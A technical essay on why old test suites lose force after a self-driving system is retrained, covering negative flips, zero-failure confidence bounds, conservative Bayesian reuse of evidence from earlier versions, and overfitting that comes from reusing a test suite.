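where $d(t)$ is the distance between the cars at time $t$ during the lane change, and $d_{\text{safe}}(t)$ is the distance required at that moment under a mathematical reading of the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. A negative margin means that the car came too close. Hauer and colleagues call a test good if it brings a correct system close to the limit and pushes a faulty one over it.

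They then took the worst scenario found for each version and ran it on all three. The table gives the margins in metres.

| Scenario | Version A (0.5 s gap) | Version B (1.2 s gap) | Version C (1.2 s gap, slower speed control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Found for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Found for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

Version A comes 14 metres too close in the scenario found for it. In the scenarios found for B and C, it has 2.6 and 20.2 metres to spare. A developer who had only those two tests would have approved version A, although it has the worst fault of the three.

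But the order of the updates matters. Hauer and colleagues built the versions in the order A, B, C, and the old tests work in that order. Version B passes the scenario found for A, and the search found no fault in B that this test should have caught. Version C fails both older tests by about 3 metres, compared with 4.2 metres in the scenario found for C.

The tests miss the fault when development happens in the reverse order. A developer might start with version B, find that the car waits too long for an opening in dense traffic, and cut the time gap to 0.5 seconds. On the stored scenario, the margin would shrink from 2.8 to 2.6 metres, which looks harmless, but the worst margin a new search can find would fall from 2.8 metres to minus 14.

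The experiment therefore shows that a test that is demanding for one version won't necessarily be demanding for the next. It doesn't show that reuse always fails, and Hauer and colleagues say that some tests can be reused.

The table also suggests caution about which tests to keep. In the scenario found for A, version B has 5.6 metres to spare, twice its smallest margin, yet this is the test that would expose the shorter time gap. In the scenario found for C, version B has more than 20 metres to spare, so the test looks trivial, but version C does worst in it. CRISP, which ranks tests by the old software's margins, would rank both below the scenario found for B, and a developer short of time might never run them.

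Hauer and colleagues argue that if the best test for one version misses a fault in another, weaker tests are less likely to find it. But in their own experiment, the test that caught the fault in version A was fairly weak for version B. A suite of many scenarios spread across the parameter ranges would probably do better than any of these three tests alone, but the experiment didn't include such a suite.

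The study also did not include retraining. Its three versions differ in settings that the researchers changed by hand, one at a time. The researchers deliberately kept the changes small, and they expect old tests to carry over even less well between systems with different designs. The same may be true of a retrained network, though light retraining could also change the driving less than a new time gap does.

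*AdvSim* (2021) tested systems that differed more from one another. It altered the movement of one vehicle in recorded traffic, searching for changes that would make a given planner collide. It did this for four planners, then tested each planner on the scenes found for the others. One planner, P3, collided in 32.0% of the scenes found for it, but in only 6.8% to 14.0% of those found for the other three. It collided in 8.5% of the original scenes, so one set of scenes meant to make another planner collide was slightly easier for P3 than the original traffic. The planner with the most collisions in the original scenes collided in 21% to 26% of each set, whichever planner the set was made for. These results show that a scene can be hard for one planner and easy for another. They don't estimate the effect of retraining, because the planners were separate systems rather than successive versions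 of one, and the tests were open-loop.

Hauer and colleagues accept reusing old tests when an engineer can argue that the relevant driving behaviour hasn't changed. For ordinary software, engineers base such arguments on the assumption that an edit has local effects. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that this assumption doesn't hold in autonomous systems. After retraining, an engineer would have to support the argument with tests, which again raises the question of whether the old tests are good enough.

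### A higher total with new mistakes

Tests that still work can mislead a developer who looks only at their total. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the old version passes 900 of 1,000 scenarios. The new version passes 50 of the 100 that the old one failed, but fails 30 of the 900 that the old one passed. It now passes 920, and

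$$\text{change in pass rate} = \text{positive flip rate} - \text{negative flip rate} = 5\% - 3\% = 2\%$$

The new version passes more tests in total, but it fails 30 that the old version passed. If most of those 30 involve cyclists at night, the update may have made the car less safe for cyclists.

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon showed how common this is in image recognition. They compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If half of the disagreements go each way, replacing one network with the other produces negative flips on 5.2% of all images with no change in accuracy. Starting the new network from the old one's weights, as developers often do when they retrain, didn't prevent flips.

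Yan and colleagues then tried to train networks that flip less. Their method, focal distillation, penalises the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, and does so more heavily where the old network was right:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i \,(1 + 5c_i)\,D_i$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far apart the two networks' outputs for image $i$ are, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old network classified the image correctly and 0 if it didn't. A difference therefore counts six times as much on an image the old network got right. In a test with a smaller type of network, this method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks, for both the old version and the new one, brought the flip rate down to 1.70%. But that takes about 16 times the computation, and Yan and colleagues considered it impractical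 for large systems.

The method helped much less when the new network had to learn additional categories. After the researchers doubled the number of categories from 500 to 1,000, the flip rate on the original 500 was 8.05% without treatment and 7.07% with the better form of focal distillation. Driving systems are commonly retrained for a similar reason, such as to recognise a new kind of scooter. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to solve this problem by preserving the margin by which the network scored the right category above the others. It also notes that an update can overturn confident predictions as well as borderline ones.

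*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to robustness, since an update can also make a network vulnerable where the old one was not. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that requires training to keep the flip rate at zero or below a chosen limit. The paper itself uses the same kind of constraint while teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer. Such a limit applies only to the examples on which developers measure it, so new flips can still appear on others.

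If engineers could predict which cases will flip, they could test those first. Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict flips in language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 on a multiple-choice exam, but it missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. That is 29.3% of the formerly correct answers, or 12.2% of all 3,000 questions by the definition that Yan and colleagues use. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3 missed only 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. The exam flips were concentrated where the old model had been unsure, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses that the new model didn't repeat.

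Sheng and Lu tested whether a model's confidence or the distance between the two models' outputs could predict the flips. The most useful signal varied by task and by update. Developers therefore have no reliable way to retest only the vulnerable cases.

### When the test software changes too

Counting flips assumes that both versions took the same test under the same conditions. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model made by Meta, without changing its weights. They changed only the software that runs and scores the tests, so every difference in the results came from that software.

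Each of their 506 tests pairs a physically possible video with an impossible one, such as a video of a solid object passing through a barrier. The model predicts how each video continues, and the test software picks the one with the smaller prediction error as the possible one. Under their method, TetraState, the software makes this choice four times, each time giving the model a different amount of video before it predicts. A test counts as correct if at least three choices are right, wrong if at most one is, and inconclusive if two are. A test regresses if fewer choices are right than before.

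One revision altered the way the software used the preceding video. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%. But 114 tests regressed and 100 improved, and the number of correct tests actually fell, from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because it leaves out inconclusive tests, which had become more common:

$$\frac{228}{470} = 48.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{226}{442} = 51.1\%$$

A release gate that only required accuracy not to fall would have accepted this revision. Comparing the majority verdict on each test before and after the revision would have been better, but still would have missed 43 of the 114 regressions. In 35 of those, the model went from being right all four times to three times out of four, so the majority verdict was still correct.

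A smaller revision fixed a bug that made the software average meaningless zeros into its scores. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 48.5%, while five tests regressed and six improved.

The study covers two revisions to the tests of one model, and Huo and colleagues designed this comparison after they had seen the changes. V-JEPA 2 also did no better than chance on these tests, so its verdicts may change unusually easily. Still, a self-driving developer who upgrades the simulator and retrains the network in the same month can't tell which change caused a verdict to flip. Stored results for the old version come from the old simulator, so the developer has to run the old version again in the new simulator to find out.

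### Making old tests useful again

The most direct remedy for an empty pass is to check whether the hazard arose and record "not exercised" if it didn't. For the motorway lane change, the check could require that the automated car crosses the marking while a faster car is less than 80 metres behind it. Each result is then "pass", "fail" or "not exercised", and the developer can count how many tests in the suite no longer produce the hazard they were meant to test.

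Writing these checks takes effort. Foretellix describes the methods that testing teams use now. Engineers can watch each run, which is slow and subjective. They can write rules, but every test needs its own, and complex situations need many. They can also define the other vehicles' movements relative to the automated car, so that, for example, another vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead whatever the car's speed. This works for scenarios that engineers design themselves but is difficult for recordings, where every path is already fixed.

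The company proposes that engineers describe a test's purpose in plain English and let an AI system judge whether the run fulfilled it. It has published no results on how often the judgement is right, and if the system wrongly answers "fulfilled", engineers would still be relying on a run that didn't test what it was meant to. *AutonomyLens* (2026) focuses more on the description itself, and proposes storing each scenario's objective, surroundings, other road users and sources of difficulty in a structured form that engineers can inspect and revise. A language model may draft these entries, but people review them.

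Even a correct check is of limited use, because a hazard can arise and still be trivial. In the scenario found for version C, version B does change lanes behind the other car, but with 20 metres to spare. Engineers could tighten the check to require a small margin, but then a car that had become safer couldn't satisfy it. A result of "not exercised" doesn't mean the car is at fault. If the retrained version now slows down before the conflict develops, the update may be an improvement, but the developer needs a new test of the same ability before making any claim about that ability.

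Hauer and colleagues recommend producing those new tests routinely. The developer keeps the logical scenarios and searches each one again for the concrete values that are hardest for the new version. At 400 runs per search, a library of 200 logical scenarios would need 80,000 runs for every update. If each version takes only its own hardest tests, the two versions have no test in common. The developer therefore also has to run the newly found scenarios on the old version, to check whether a failure is new or an old weakness that nobody had found.

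A search can also look directly for differences between versions. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe such a method, CoCoMagic, in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*. It runs both versions on the same scenario and on an altered copy of it. Engineers specify how the car's behaviour in the two scenarios should be related, for example that the car shouldn't drive faster when the only change is an added pedestrian. The search then looks for scenarios in which one version breaks such a rule much more severely than the other. Engineers therefore don't have to define correct behaviour for each new scenario, which is useful when a search produces thousands.

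To keep the results relevant, the search starts from scenarios taken from real driving data and penalises those that differ too much from that data. In simulation with the Interfuser driving system, CoCoMagic found more distinct and severe differences than the search methods it was compared with. However, its rules have to be correct, and a fault that affects both halves of a pair equally won't violate the rules. Like any search, it may also miss differences.

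Comparing results case by case reveals the flips that a total hides, but the developer must then decide what to do about them. A release rule that allows no negative flips would probably block almost every retrained network. If driving scenarios flipped at the 2.35% rate that Yan and colleagues reached with focal distillation, a suite of 13,000 would produce about 300 negative flips. That rate comes from image recognition, so the figure for driving could be much lower or higher, but engineers should expect more than a handful.

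Some of those flips will be noise, which repeated runs of both versions help to remove. Others may come from more cautious driving, as in Waymo's pedestrian crossings. The engineers have to examine the remaining cases and judge how serious each one is, because the flip rate doesn't measure severity.

To test for a known fault, the suite needs close variants of the original failure. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tries to generate such variants from the fault's root cause. It starts with failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, which an automatic tool had found by repeatedly altering simulated scenarios. For each failure, a language model describes what went wrong, for instance that another vehicle partly blocked the car's route and the car neither slowed down nor steered around it. The model then proposes changes to the weather, the route or the other vehicles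 that should preserve this conflict. Fixed rules turn the proposals into runnable scenarios, and people review the results.

The review is necessary because two collisions can have different causes. The researchers compared 180 Bug2Scenario variants with 180 from a simpler method, which gave the language model only a summary of the scenario and the type of failure. Both sets came from the same 30 failures and the same six language models. Of the Bug2Scenario variants, 94 triggered some kind of failure, but only 65 clearly reproduced the original mechanism, compared with 53 for the simpler method. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Including partial matches, the counts were 99 and 80, a difference much less likely to arise by chance (p = 0.011).

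The method did worst on failures that involved a collision, where a safety tester would need it most. There were twelve of these among the original failures. Based on the percentages that Cao and colleagues report, only 8 of the 72 variants made from them clearly kept the mechanism, fewer than the 11 that the simpler method produced. Further attempts on nine difficult failures, using feedback from the earlier runs, succeeded for three, after which more attempts did not help.

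Cao and colleagues suggest that engineers rerun these variants after an update to see whether the old mechanism has disappeared. They didn't test this, and they ran all their variants on the software that had the fault. After retraining the car, engineers would again have to check that the other vehicle still blocks its route. If it does, and the car copes in many variants, they have good evidence that this particular fault has not returned.

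## What failure rate does a clean pass rule out?

Suppose the hazard still arises in every old test, engineers have investigated every negative flip, and the retrained car completes 10,000 runs without a failure. The developer now wants to claim that the car's failure rate in use is below a stated bound. A short formula gives a valid bound if the runs meet certain conditions, but most scenario suites don't meet them.

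### Zero failures in n runs

Let $p$ be the probability that the car fails in any one run. If the runs are independent, the car gets through $n$ of them without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. A car that fails once in 1,000 runs would have less than one chance in 20,000 of completing 10,000, so a clean result all but excludes that failure rate. A car that fails once in 100,000 runs would complete them nine times out of ten, so the result can't exclude that rate. Testers usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the highest failure rate that the clean runs leave open:

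$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a scenario is run n times without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Ten thousand clean runs therefore put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 per scenario.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the car's failure rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability also requires a judgement about how likely different failure rates were before the tests.

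Ruling out a low failure rate takes many runs. In Myers and Saigol's example, the limit was one severe outcome in 10 million runs. A car exactly at that limit would still complete 10 million clean runs 37% of the time. Ruling out that rate at the 5% level takes about 30 million clean runs.

The bound on the failure rate can still be calculated if some runs fail. With one failure in 10,000 runs, it rises from 3.0 to about 4.7 in 10,000, and with two failures it rises to 6.3. But these figures apply only to the version of the car that failed. If engineers repair it and repeat the same runs, the formula no longer applies, for reasons explained below.

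### 275 million miles, for one version

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied the formula to road testing, with each mile as a run. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

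miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Covering that distance without a death would take a lot of luck or a very safe car. A car exactly as safe as the human average would have a 5% chance of doing it. The chance rises to 22% for a car twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to bound the injury rate at that level.

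Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016, so distance alone is less of an obstacle than it was. But the formula assumes a constant failure rate, and after retraining, the car runs a different network from the one that drove the earlier miles. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, puts this first among the limits of the RAND calculation. He writes that every software update, perhaps every week, potentially invalidates the experience before it. He adds that the human crash rate is hard to determine because it varies with many factors, and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering figure.

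If the system is updated weekly, the hundred cars in the example drive only about 420,000 miles on each version, too few to show that it is as safe as a human driver. A week without a death rules out only death rates above roughly 710 per 100 million miles, which is 650 times the human rate.

Some safety standards treat earlier experience just as strictly. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past operation only for an identical system used under identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021).

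A developer with enough computers can simulate millions of scenarios on every new version. Running that many helps only if someone judges each run correctly, the runs are independent, and testers draw them at random from the operational profile.

### Runs that count for less than they seem to

The bound is weaker if the pass criterion misses some dangerous runs. If it detects only half of them, a clean result on 10,000 runs shows that detected failures are rarer than 3 in 10,000, and the bound on all failures is 6 in 10,000. The developer seldom knows what share of dangerous runs the criterion detects.

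Judging a decision is harder still when the system's own action prevents engineers from seeing what would have happened without it. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a safety monitor that can overrule a car's driving plan. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. Salako and Muhammad assume that this reconstruction is right and study the effect of missing detail. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log might record only the total of four errors. They found that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

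Dependence between runs can weaken the bound much more. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 500 recorded situations with 20 small variations of each. If the car always passes or fails all 20 variations together, the developer has only 500 independent results, and the bound is 60 in 10,000 instead of 3. Real variations are partly dependent, so the bound falls between these two figures. Driving data have the same problem because a monitor's decision at one moment is closely related to its decision a moment later. Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best".

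More clean runs don't necessarily solve the problem of correlated tests. A long clean record is likely with a car that has a low failure rate, but also with a worse car whose runs are so alike that one success nearly guarantees the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor gives the second explanation some probability, further clean runs can eventually reduce confidence in the bound on the failure rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops bounds that don't assume independence, but the assessor has to state beliefs about how the tests might depend on one another.

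### A suite is not a random sample

Waymo's engineers chose their scenarios to separate quick reactions from slow ones, and other developers store the cases in which earlier versions failed. These are sensible ways to build a suite, but neither resembles drawing situations at random from real traffic. To see what a clean pass on such a suite is worth, it helps to sort everything the car meets in use into types. Let $w_i$ be the share of real situations that belong to type $i$, and $p_i$ the car's failure rate in that type. Let $w_{\text{out}}$ be the share outside the suite, meaning the probability that a situation belongs to no type represented there, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the failure rate in those situations. The failure rate in use is then

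$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i + w_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

The suite provides evidence about the $p_i$, but not about the weights or $p_{\text{out}}$. The weights have to come from data on real driving.

Consider the represented types first, and suppose that within each type testers do draw the concrete values at random from real frequencies. The number of runs per type is still the developer's choice. Ordinary lane keeping might make up 90% of what the car meets but only 1,000 of the 10,000 runs, because engineers would rather test difficult manoeuvres. A thousand clean runs leave open a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 for lane keeping, and lane keeping is nine tenths of the driving, so the bound on the total is about 27 in 10,000, nine times the figure that the simple formula gives. In general, with $n_i$ clean runs of type $i$,

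$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i \;\lesssim\; 3 \cdot \max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

In the worst case, all the failures that the tests couldn't rule out are in the type with the fewest runs relative to its frequency. If the runs match real frequencies exactly, the expression reduces to $3/n$.

A car that passed 9,000 hard tests can probably manage an easy task like lane keeping, but that conclusion relies on a further claim about the tests. According to Salako and colleagues, a developer must show two things to establish that a harder-than-real mix of tests errs on the safe side. Within each type, the tests must follow the same distribution as real use, and the types that the developer over-represents must be the ones in which this system fails more often. They allow for doubt on both points, since the software that generates the tests may have defects and the developer may have misjudged which types are demanding.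 The second point is harder to show for a retrained car, because developers know which types are demanding mainly from earlier versions. In the lane-change experiment by Hauer and colleagues, a shorter time gap was enough to change which scenario was the hardest.

There are good reasons to test rare types more heavily all the same. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, estimate the failure rate from $t_i$ clean tests of each type as

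$$\sum_i w_i \cdot \frac{1}{2 + t_i}$$

The fraction, a rule that goes back to Laplace, gives an untested type a failure probability of one half and a type with 10,000 clean tests about 1 in 10,000. The latter is a third of the 95% bound because the rule gives an expected value rather than an upper limit. For a fixed number of tests, the sum is smallest when $2+t_i$ is proportional to the square root of the type's frequency, so a type that is 100 times rarer should get roughly a tenth as many tests rather than a hundredth. Haensel and colleagues also weight each type of failure by the harm it does, which shifts more tests towards severe cases. A developer can therefore over-represent rare types and still support the claim about the failure rate by weighting the results by each type's frequency, but many suites have no such weights.

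The total failure rate also includes failures in situations outside the suite. The clean runs put no limit on $p_{\text{out}}$, so on this evidence alone it could be as high as 1, and the bound on the total can't fall below $w_{\text{out}}$. If the share outside the suite is 1 in 10,000 and the runs follow real frequencies within the rest, the bound falls as follows.

| Clean runs | Bound for represented types, per 10,000 situations | Bound for all situations, per 10,000 |
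|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 10 million | 0.003 | 1.003 |

The developer gains almost nothing from runs after the first 100,000. If one in 10,000 situations is of a kind the test set doesn't represent, a car that meets 100 situations an hour would meet one of these every 100 hours. Even after a clean pass on ten million runs, the car could still fail every time it meets one.

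A competent car will handle most of the odd situations that the suite leaves out, much as an experienced driver does. If these make up one in 10,000 situations and the car's failure rate in them, $p_{\text{out}}$, is 1%, they add only one failure per million situations. But estimating $p_{\text{out}}$ takes evidence from outside the suite, such as tests on situations that the developer had no part in choosing. Estimating the share of situations that the suite leaves out also takes outside data. And retraining can raise $p_{\text{out}}$ from 1% to 5% without changing the result of any stored test.

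### Borrowing evidence from the old version

Throwing away the old version's record after every update seems wasteful, and Salako and colleagues agree. They write that small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old evidence remains relevant, only somewhat less so. It is hard to say how much less, but conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed by Strigini, Littlewood, Bishop, Zhao and others, can be used for this.

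Ordinary Bayesian inference begins with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each failure rate before any testing. Clean runs then shift probability from high failure rates to low ones. When the tests contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one. In the conservative version, the assessor states only partial beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then reports the result for the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

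Salako and colleagues give figures for a single car. Before testing, its assessor is 90% confident that it causes at most one fatal event in 10 billion miles. The assessor wants to be 95% confident of a weaker claim, at most one in 100 million, which is roughly the human rate. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% of probability just above one in 100 million, where clean miles take longest to discredit it. After $n$ clean miles the confidence is

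$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-10})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-10})^n + 0.1\,(1-10^{-8})^n}$$

and it reaches 95% at about 75 million miles. The zero-failure formula needs 300 million for the same bound. The prior belief has replaced three quarters of the driving, so it had better rest on something solid, such as the record of similar systems from the same development process.

With an update, the assessor needs a further belief, that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine what happens when that belief is doubtful. In their simplest case the assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. Nothing in those beliefs limits how bad the replacement is in the other 10% of cases, so the worst case is that it always fails:

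$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1009$$

The expected failure rate is 100 times the old one, entirely because of the doubt.

If the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident in the replacement, the worst-case expected failure rate starts at 11%. It falls to 0.5% after ten clean tests and to 0.104% after 1,000. Even after 10,000 clean tests it is still 0.1%, the bound for the old system, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow the new system to fail at exactly that rate. To get below that, the assessor needs a further belief, such as that the old system may contain no faults at all. This can be plausible for a simple reactor shutdown program, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* rules it out for automated driving, which relies on imperfect machine learning.

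Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The old distribution includes some very high failure rates, which a few clean tests would rule out. If the update has reduced those rates to moderate ones, the new system is better, but ruling out the moderate rates takes many more clean tests. For one of their example distributions, after 100,000 clean tests, this prior gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million, while the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 26 in a million.

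The old version's clean miles can also count against the new one. Salako and colleagues assume 90% prior confidence that each version meets its engineering goal and 95% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. Under these assumptions, the old version's clean miles raise confidence in the new one up to about 460 million miles, but further clean miles lower it. This happens because an assessor can believe that updates usually do no harm and still suspect that an excellent version is hard to match, a suspicion that matters more as the old version's record improves. When the old version has only a short record, a calculation that combines both versions' records requires more miles from the new version than one that ignores the old version.

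A stronger belief removes the paradox. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, suppose that the new version is no worse with probability $\varphi$ *whatever* the old version's failure rate happens to be. Clean miles by the old version then always help, but only up to a limit. With an unlimited clean record for the old version and $n$ clean miles for the new one, the worst-case confidence that the new version meets the required rate $r$ is

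$$\frac{\varphi\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varphi\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\varphi)(1-r)^n}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the stricter engineering goal. Before the new version has driven at all, $n$ is zero and the confidence is simply $\varphi$. So if the assessor is 90% sure that the update did no harm, a perfect record of any length gives 90% confidence in the updated car. With the same two rates as in the single-car example, reaching 95% would take another 75 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it would take 157 million. (The result applies when the assessor trusts the update more than the claim that either version meets its goal.)

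The conclusion therefore depends on how an assessor could justify $\varphi$. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system. The new version can then fail only where the old one failed, unless the design contains a mistake, which is rare. This argument doesn't carry over to retraining, because a retrained network commonly gets wrong some cases that its predecessor got right. Salako and colleagues suggest basing the value on how often similar changes have made a system less reliable in the past. But a developer who retrains every few weeks seldom learns the true failure rate of any version, and so can't tell which past updates raised it. Stored tests can show that an update did worse on the suite, but that doesn't establish that its true failure rate rose.

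The value of old evidence depends on the case. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through an example in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because adverse situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. With that confidence, a thousand clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. For a retrained network, the same number of old scenarios could well replace fewer new ones, because there is no equivalent of a weather record to show that the new weights are safer than the old.

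Confidence can also grow in steps after release. Bishop and colleagues, as summarised by Salako and Muhammad, link the size of each deployment stage to a conservative prediction of failure-free driving, so that a version drives little while there is little evidence that it is safe.

### The same suite, for the twentieth time

These bounds all assume that the test cases are new to the version being tested. A release gate reuses its suite, which changes what a pass means even if the cases were originally a perfect random sample.

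Take a suite of 1,000 random cases, and suppose that every candidate the engineers produce fails in 0.3% of real situations. One candidate has a chance of

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 5\%$$

of passing without a failure, which is the error that the zero-failure formula accepts. But if the first candidate fails, the engineers build another. If 20 candidates fail on unrelated cases, the chance that at least one passes is

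$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

and the developer releases that one. It is no better than the other 19. The report that accompanies it may well say "1,000 runs, no failures", which is true.

The damage depends on how much the engineers learn from each attempt. If they never see the cases and are told only "pass" or "fail", every result before the first pass is "fail", so the particular cases in the suite can't influence what they build next. The chance that any of 20 candidates with failure rates of at least 0.3% passes is then at most $20 \times 0.997^n$, however similar the candidates are. About 2,000 cases keep this below 5%, and 3,300 would be enough for a thousand candidates, so a hidden suite loses its value slowly as it is reused. If the engineers can look at the failing cases, what they build next depends on which cases those were, and no such simple correction applies.

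In practice, engineers look at the failed cases so that they can repair the faults. Retraining on those cases can make the suite understate the failure rate. Suppose a car fails in 1% of real situations and therefore in about 100 of 10,000 random test cases. The engineers add those 100 cases to the training data and retrain until the car passes them all. Suppose some of the improvement carries over to similar situations and removes 40% of the failures on the road. The suite now shows no failures, so the formula puts the failure rate below 0.03%. The true rate is 0.6%, which is 20 times that bound, and a fresh sample of 10,000 cases would turn up about 60 failures.

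Safety engineers knew about this problem before machine learning made it common. Salako and colleagues note that developers usually repair software after a failure and reassess it from scratch, and that the new assessment may be too optimistic if it ignores the earlier fault.

Statisticians call the general problem adaptive data analysis, because the analyst adapts each new question to the answers so far. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. Engineers work freely with one set of data, while a program keeps a second set hidden. When they submit a candidate, the program compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program reports only the score on the open set, so the engineers learn almost nothing about the hidden one. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden set's score with some random noise added. It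 can do this only a limited number of times before the developer needs new data.

The Ladder mechanism, which Blum and Hardt published in the same year for machine-learning competitions, is simpler. It reports a new score only if an entry beats the previous best score by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. Competitors therefore can't gain by submitting hundreds of slightly different entries and following tiny differences in the results.

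Both methods suit average accuracy better than rare failures. With a few thousand test cases, the noise and the margins are typically a percentage point or more, which is far too coarse for a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. Both methods also work by withholding detail, but an engineer needs to see the run to fix a lane change. A developer can avoid this second problem by keeping two collections of test cases, one open and one sealed. Engineers can inspect and reuse the open collection as often as they like, and it remains a good check that known faults have not returned. The sealed collection is a random sample from real driving. If anyone inspects a sealed case, it moves to the open collection and a newly sampled case must replace it. Only the sealed cases can support the zero-failure bound, and collecting enough of them is expensive.

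Automation makes the problem more pressing, because a program can produce candidates much faster than a team of engineers can. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) is about AI agents that reuse a benchmark to decide which changes to themselves to keep. For pass/fail tests, it gives an exact lower bound on the improvement at a chosen error level, so a higher score alone is not enough for a change to count as an improvement.

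Evidence suggests that test sets wear out more slowly than the theory allows. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, in nearly the same order, and the latest models kept their advantage. They should have lost most of it if researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test images.

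This is reassuring about comparisons between versions, but less so about a clean pass. Competitors in image recognition were trying to raise an average score, and their models still made thousands of errors on the test set. A developer with a strict release gate may instead examine each error and retrain until none remain. Accuracy was also 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images, although Recht and colleagues had followed the original selection procedure as closely as they could. They attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images rather than to overfitting. Real traffic can likewise be slightly harder than a scenario suite, and a much smaller drop than this would make a bound of 3 in 10,000 wrong.

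## What do coverage figures say about the gaps?

Clean runs put no limit on failures in situations outside the suite, so a developer needs to know how common those situations are. Developers usually answer this with a coverage figure, such as "the suite covers 95% of the ODD". Coverage is the share of a declared set of situations that the tests include, while completeness is the share of what occurs in the world that the declared set includes. If a developer lists 200 types of situation and has tests for 190, coverage is 95%. If the list omits cars carried backwards on transporters, it is incomplete, but coverage is still 95% because the missing type is in neither number.

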